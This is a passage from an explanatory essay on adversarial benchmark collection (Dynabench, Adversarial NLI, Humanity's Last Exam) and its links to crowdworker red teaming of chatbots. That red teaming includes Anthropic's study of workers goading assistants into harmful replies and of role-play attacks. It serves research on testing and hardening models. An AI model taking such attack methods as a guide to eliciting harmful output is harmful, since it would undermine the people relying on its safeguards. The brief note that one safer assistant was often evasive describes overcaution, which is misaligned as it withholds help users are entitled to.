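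The number of rounds is an obvious possible explanation for the studies' different main results, but they differed in too many other ways to confirm it. Wallace and colleagues studied NLI with about 700 training examples per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues studied question answering with about three. Wallace and colleagues also verified every example and tested on the same passages they had trained on. Retraining the target model can't be the whole explanation, because writing against a model that was never retrained still produced better data than writing without a model. Running all three of Wallace and colleagues' methods on thousands of passages, and testing the results on outside test sets, would separate some of these causes.

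Later evidence is more encouraging for hate speech. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds of dynamic collection in German. The target model improved by almost 20 points on macro-F1, on both the project's own test and the German version of HateCheck. Given equal amounts of data, rounds of examples that people wrote by hand helped more than the others, though mixing rounds collected in different ways gave more consistent gains. But the 20 points measure improvement over the starting model, so they don't show how much the same amount of standard data would have helped.

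The German project also tested large language models, and only GPT-4 scored above 80% on its data. The examples were therefore still hard for such models in 2024, but this result doesn't show that training on them would make the models more robust. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparisons by Kaushik or Wallace by training large language models.

### The case against testing on one model's failures

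A lopsided training set can still be useful if researchers mix it with other data, but a lopsided test is a bigger problem because they use it to decide which model is better. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarial collection doesn't fix what is wrong with benchmarks.

They start from the premise that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence of greater ability at the task, so the test has to cover the full range of skills the task requires. But a test made only of one model's failures leaves out the skills that model has mastered, even if they are essential. A later model can therefore score higher by making fewer errors or by making different ones, since the test lacks the examples that would expose its new errors. This gives developers an incentive to build models that are "different without being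 better", for instance by avoiding the text on which the target model was trained.

Suppose that 1,000 questions cover everything a task requires. Model A gets 900 right, and the test consists of the 100 it got wrong. Model B also gets 900 right, but only ten of its errors are on those 100 questions, so it scores 90% on the test. Model C gets 950 right, but all 50 of its errors are on the test questions, so it scores 50%. C is the most accurate of the three on the full set, but it scores 40 points lower than B on the test.

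How often this happens depends on how much models' errors overlap. Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. For each model, they used AFLite to remove the examples that were easy for it from four existing datasets, then ranked all 18 models on the rest. Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly all of them. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

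The rankings changed with the choice of filtering model. Almost every model fell several places on the test it had been used to filter, and none rose. Some of the instability is noise, since small differences change the order when scores are close. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the comparisons relied on the most debatable labels.

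These experiments used examples selected from existing ones, whereas Adversarial NLI's workers wrote new ones. Phang and colleagues had only a few datasets of newly written examples and drew no strong conclusion from them, but they saw signs of the same bias. RoBERTa scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, which workers had written to fool it, while most other models scored at chance.

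Nie and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. When they trained three models on the same data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round 1, where workers had tried to fool BERT. RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrank to less than a point on rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, which no worker had tried to fool, trailed RoBERTa by six points on round 1 but led it by two points on round 2 and four on round 3.

Some failures occur only in one trained copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained their target models on the same data with different random starting points. The new copies gave exactly the right answer to between 12% and 19% of the test questions, all of which the original models had got wrong.

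The problem has carried over to tests for large language models. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, dropped the candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then added questions inspired by those that remained. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), GPT-3 models do significantly better on the second, unfiltered group. The GPT-3 version used as the filter is no longer available, so nobody can build a matching new set of questions to check for cheating on the whole test.

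### What a low score means

Even if an adversarial test ranked models fairly, its scores would not show how capable the models are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that any model that makes mistakes will score 0% on a test made of those mistakes, and similar models will also do badly. One could also build a test on which a competent person would score zero, because careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority about a label.

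Bowman found papers that overlooked this when citing Adversarial NLI. One used the benchmark's results to claim that language models ignore negation. Kiela and colleagues came close to the same mistake when they took GPT-3's near-chance score as evidence that models were far from human performance. That score came from examples chosen because a strong model had failed on them, although GPT-3 was not a target model, so its score was not low by design.

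The verified model error rate is easier to interpret than the test score. It is calculated from everything the workers submitted, so it measures how often they fooled the model when they were trying to. The test score covers only the examples that fooled it.

### How well Dynabench's remedies work

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge many of these risks and propose three main remedies. One is to use several target models with different designs, as in Dynabench's fourth NLI round. This should reduce the unfairness to a single model family, and it would catch many of the accidental failures that Bartolo and colleagues found. Skills that all the target models have mastered would still be missing from the test. Kiela and colleagues also concede that they can't account for models that don't exist yet. They assume a varied group of good models will be a reasonable stand-in, but say they can't guarantee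 this.

They also recommend testing on every earlier round, along with good conventional tests. Old rounds test skills that early models lacked and later ones learned, so they can show whether a new model has lost them. But the rounds may never test a skill that the first target model already had, in which case only the conventional tests would cover it.

Kiela and colleagues also expect that workers will eventually expose and fix any bias if the rounds continue. But in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove that progress can stall after only three rounds when researchers simply alternate between collecting data and retraining. A design in which the steps depend on each other hierarchically guarantees more progress but is much more complex to run. Stalling isn't inevitable, since Wallace and colleagues' models kept improving for more than three rounds, but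 their task covered only ten passages.

The remaining remedy is to combine adversarial data with ordinary data, preferably text that people wrote for their own purposes. For training, this works fairly well. It removed the loss on SQuAD in *Beat the AI*, and in Kaushik and colleagues' study it narrowed the gap on outside datasets without always closing it. For testing, it addresses Bowman and Dahl's main objection, because ordinary examples test the skills that adversarial selection leaves out. But strong models will soon get nearly all the ordinary examples right, which is the problem that adversarial collection was meant to solve. Reporting separate scores for the adversarial and ordinary examples would at least show which part of the test still distinguishes between models.

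Bowman and Dahl themselves think adversarial competitions could be useful. In these, people try to fool several systems and the organizers compare how hard each one is to fool. Because people target each system directly, none scores better just because its errors differ from those of the model that earlier examples were written to fool. Dynabench already records most of what such a competition needs, but the organizers would have to use equally skilled workers, the same contexts and the same pay for every model.

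## What did red teaming and later benchmarks take from the method?

In red teaming, people try to make an AI system behave badly so that its developers can find and fix the faults. The first researchers to hire crowdworkers to do this to chatbots included some who had worked on Adversarial NLI, and they used nearly the same cycle of attack and retraining. Later benchmarks mostly kept one rule, that a question counts only if leading models fail it, and used questions written by specialists.

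### Offensive messages that a classifier missed

Emily Dinan and Jason Weston of Facebook AI Research co-wrote Adversarial NLI, and Weston had also worked on the dragon-training game in *Mastering the Dungeon*. Shortly before Adversarial NLI appeared, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to detecting offensive language. The first classifier was a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. The instructions defined an acceptable message as one that is "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".

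Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 offensive messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each one. From round 2 onward, a message had to fool the original classifier as well as the latest one. Workers could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each, but the points didn't affect their pay. The average score fell from 4.56 points in round 1 to 1.6 in round 3.

Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of those messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% of the adversarial messages in each round. Workers trying to fool the classifier relied more on negation, figurative language and general knowledge.

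The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores after training on each kind of message. F1 here combines the share of offensive messages the classifier caught with the share of its warnings that were correct.

| Messages added to the Wikipedia training data | Wikipedia comments | Messages written with no classifier to fool | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
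| Standard | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, since every adversarial message had fooled the original classifier. As with question answering, training on adversarial data helped most against further attacks and lowered scores on ordinary text by a few points. On the Wikipedia comments, the drop came from false alarms. The adversarially trained classifier caught more of the offensive comments than the original did (86% versus 82%), but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%.

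Dinan and colleagues then had workers continue an existing conversation with an offensive reply. The average score rose again, to 2.89, even though workers now faced the classifier from the end of round 3. With a conversation to refer to, they could be insulting without using offensive words. In one example, a speaker mentions a love of reading, and the other, who has been talking about cooking, answers "reading the menu doesnt count".

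### Attacks on a chatbot's own replies

So far, people had written the offensive text and the model had only classified it. Dinan and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting the same strategy for models that generate text. Dinan and Weston pursued this the following year in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

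Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations with chatbots and try to goad them into unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, estimated how much of the population would agree. Three other people then checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. Since the chatbots wrote about half of all messages, roughly one in four of their replies was offensive.

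Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a new safety classifier, which screened both the user's messages and the chatbot's. When it flagged a message, the chatbot gave a stock reply or proposed a new subject. This worked better than screening with existing classifiers. A chatbot could avoid all offense by always giving the stock reply, but it would be useless, so they also measured how engaging people found the conversations. NLI doesn't need this second measure, because avoiding the question counts as a wrong answer.

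### Anthropic's red team

The AI company Anthropic used Mechanical Turk for a much larger project. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) name Bot-Adversarial Dialogue as one of the two projects most similar to theirs. They describe their work as "heavily inspired by" earlier efforts to find the weaknesses of language classifiers. One co-author was Bowman, who had criticized tests built from model failures a year earlier.

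"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" reports 38,961 attacks by 324 workers in the United States. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. The study recruited 307 workers through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

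In each conversation, a worker tried to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. The assistant offered two replies at every turn, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded. The rate would probably be lower for an ordinary user making the same requests, because workers had two chances per turn and always continued from the worse reply.

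Ganguli and colleagues also used the workers' choices to train a "preference model", which scores how harmless a reply is, and then used that model to build two safer assistants. Workers attacked four types of assistant, in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which one they had been given.

| Type of assistant | How it worked | How well it resisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model shown one sample conversation | The baseline |
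| Prompted | The same, shown 14 conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Little better than the baseline |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and the worker saw the two that the preference model scored as least harmful | Best by the workers' ratings, at every size |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The researchers trained the prompted model to write replies that the preference model scores highly | Better with size by the preference model's scores, with no clear trend in the workers' ratings |

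The result for the prompted assistant is a good argument for using human attackers. Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed list of prompts, had found that the sample conversations made models much less toxic. But the sample conversations had almost no benefit against people who could adapt to the assistant's replies.

The evidence that reinforcement learning made larger models safer is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the same preference model that the researchers had trained these assistants to score well on. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that good scores were therefore to be expected. The workers' ratings, which don't have this problem, showed no clear improvement with size. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, but often because the assistant was evasive.

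Paying per conversation led some workers to reuse a template. They asked for an insult that started with a given letter and was about a given group, and changed the letter and the group each time. SNLI's workers had also reused formulas under the same kind of payment.

### Failure without an answer key

Unlike an answer in NLI, a chatbot's reply has no correct label to compare it with, so someone has to judge whether it was bad enough to count. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the workers decide.

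To find out whether other people would agree, they had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, half of them on the largest prompted assistant and half on the largest one trained by reinforcement learning. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Among the three reviewers and the original worker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. When they also left out the original worker, it reached 0.55, still only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

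A verified model error rate requires a shared standard of error, and these reviewers didn't have one. Success rates from different red teaming projects therefore can't be compared unless the same people, or people following the same detailed rules, judged both. Comparisons within a project are safer, because the same pool of workers rated every assistant.

Another difficulty was that some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and neither they nor the reviewers necessarily knew enough to tell whether the answer would work. A reply that sounds alarming but is technically wrong may do little harm. Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist organizations to attack the models in such areas. They also noticed that no crowdworker had asked for malicious computer code, although the models had learned some programming, and that the published data lacked a successful type of role-play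 attack found by Anthropic's own staff.

Ganguli and colleagues also describe a project in which language models wrote the attacks, using crowdworkers' conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue as a starting point. They planned to compare these attacks with those written by people, but had not yet done so.

### Experts, prizes and questions that models fail

Benchmark makers faced the same shortage of expertise, and models were again scoring too high on existing tests for those tests to be useful, the problem that had led to Adversarial NLI. Models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, by the time *Nature* published its version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had built the new exam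 to replace such tests.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited specialists to submit difficult questions with short, checkable answers. Software tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made the writers of accepted questions co-authors of the paper.

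Phan and colleagues cite Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, and their contributors include a Max Bartolo, apparently the researcher who led *Beat the AI* and worked on Dynabench. These links don't prove that the organizers got their design from Dynabench, because writing exam questions that a rival can't answer is an old idea. The organizers also didn't retrain a model on the questions and send the writers back for another round, which was the dynamic part of Dynabench.

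Workers on Adversarial NLI earned a Mechanical Turk bonus for any confirmed model error, even an uninteresting one. For these prizes, fooling the models only qualified a question for review, and the organizers gave the large payments to the questions they judged best.

Some organizers have since loosened the rule. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), experts wrote mathematical questions and tried them on five models, and a question was eligible if no more than three solved it. The guidelines also ruled out questions that models would fail only because of misleading notation or unpublished source material. A test built this way keeps some questions that good models can already answer, which partly addresses the objection that selecting for failure leaves out the skills models have mastered. The procedure closely resembles Dynabench's use of several target models, but the resemblance alone doesn't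 show that Dynabench influenced it.

### Wrong answers among the hardest questions

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answers, since a model that answers correctly will disagree with the answer key. Let *e* be the share of submitted questions whose official answer is wrong, and *f* the share of sound questions that the models fail. If models never happen to give the same wrong answer as the key, the share of bad questions among those that pass the filter is:

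e / ( e + (1 − e) × f )

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer, and models fail all of these. If models also fail 20% of the sound questions, about 21% of the selected questions are bad. If better models fail only 5% of the sound ones, the share rises to 51%. Having other people confirm each answer, as in Adversarial NLI, is much harder when only a few specialists understand the question.

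Outside researchers found many faults in Humanity's Last Exam. The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had experts examine all 2,500 questions, with answers from leading models as a further check. It certified 668 questions without changes, repaired and certified another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

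More than 668 answers may have been right, because Zhai and colleagues certified questions conservatively, and some of the faults they list concern ambiguous wording, formatting or the written explanation. The gain in scores may be slightly inflated, because the auditors consulted models' answers when deciding what to repair, although experts made the final decisions.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI later released their own refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

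In Phan and colleagues' paper, the best score on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools. The early scores were low by design, because the organizers had removed questions that models of that period could answer, and the comparison is uneven because the newer model used tools. Still, the increase is far too large for either the filtering or the tools to explain.

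The new score also bears on the audit. If Fable 5.2 took the original exam, it matched the official answer on about 1,855 questions, at least 1,187 of which Zhai and colleagues had not certified as published. Most of the official answers to those questions are therefore probably correct, unless the model had seen them in training or found them online.

### How crowdworkers lost the work

Untrained crowdworkers had been losing this role for years before Mechanical Turk closed, mainly because models became harder to fool. Dinan and colleagues' workers went from beating the classifier almost every time to failing most of the time within three rounds. Writing a question that the leading models of 2025 would get wrong often required graduate-level knowledge, and so did checking it.

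Researchers also became less sure that a person was doing the work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had AI models do their tasks for them. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cited the estimate when the closure became public. It came from a summarizing task, which is easy to hand over to a model, so the share may have been lower in other kinds of work. But adversarial data collection is especially vulnerable because it depends on verifiers to establish that a person can answer what the model can't, and a verifier who pastes the question into a chatbot provides no evidence of that.

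Workers had their own reasons to leave Mechanical Turk. Krista Pawloski, who began working there in 2008 and later helped lead the workers' organization Turkopticon, describes the conditions in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026), an article for the magazine In These Times. Requesters used pseudonyms, often paid far below the minimum wage, and could refuse to pay for finished work without consequences. Content moderation jobs exposed many workers to hundreds of disturbing images. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. Anthropic's red team earned at least twice that, so this kind of research was among the better-paid work on the platform.

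Kauffman, who also organized with Turkopticon, adds that faulty algorithms suspended accounts, that requesters rejected completed work in bulk, and that Amazon's security system could ban people for sharing an IP address with a family member. Workers faced these risks no matter how much a research team paid.

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, and announced the closure in a banner in late August. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, so most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard the news from each other. The platform shut permanently on September 30 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions, after which Amazon approved the rest automatically.

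Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk. Pawloski says the company had been withdrawing investment for years while competitors such as Mercor and Prolific took its business. The Next Web notes that the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, at higher prices. Scale AI, one of these firms, helped build Humanity's Last Exam.
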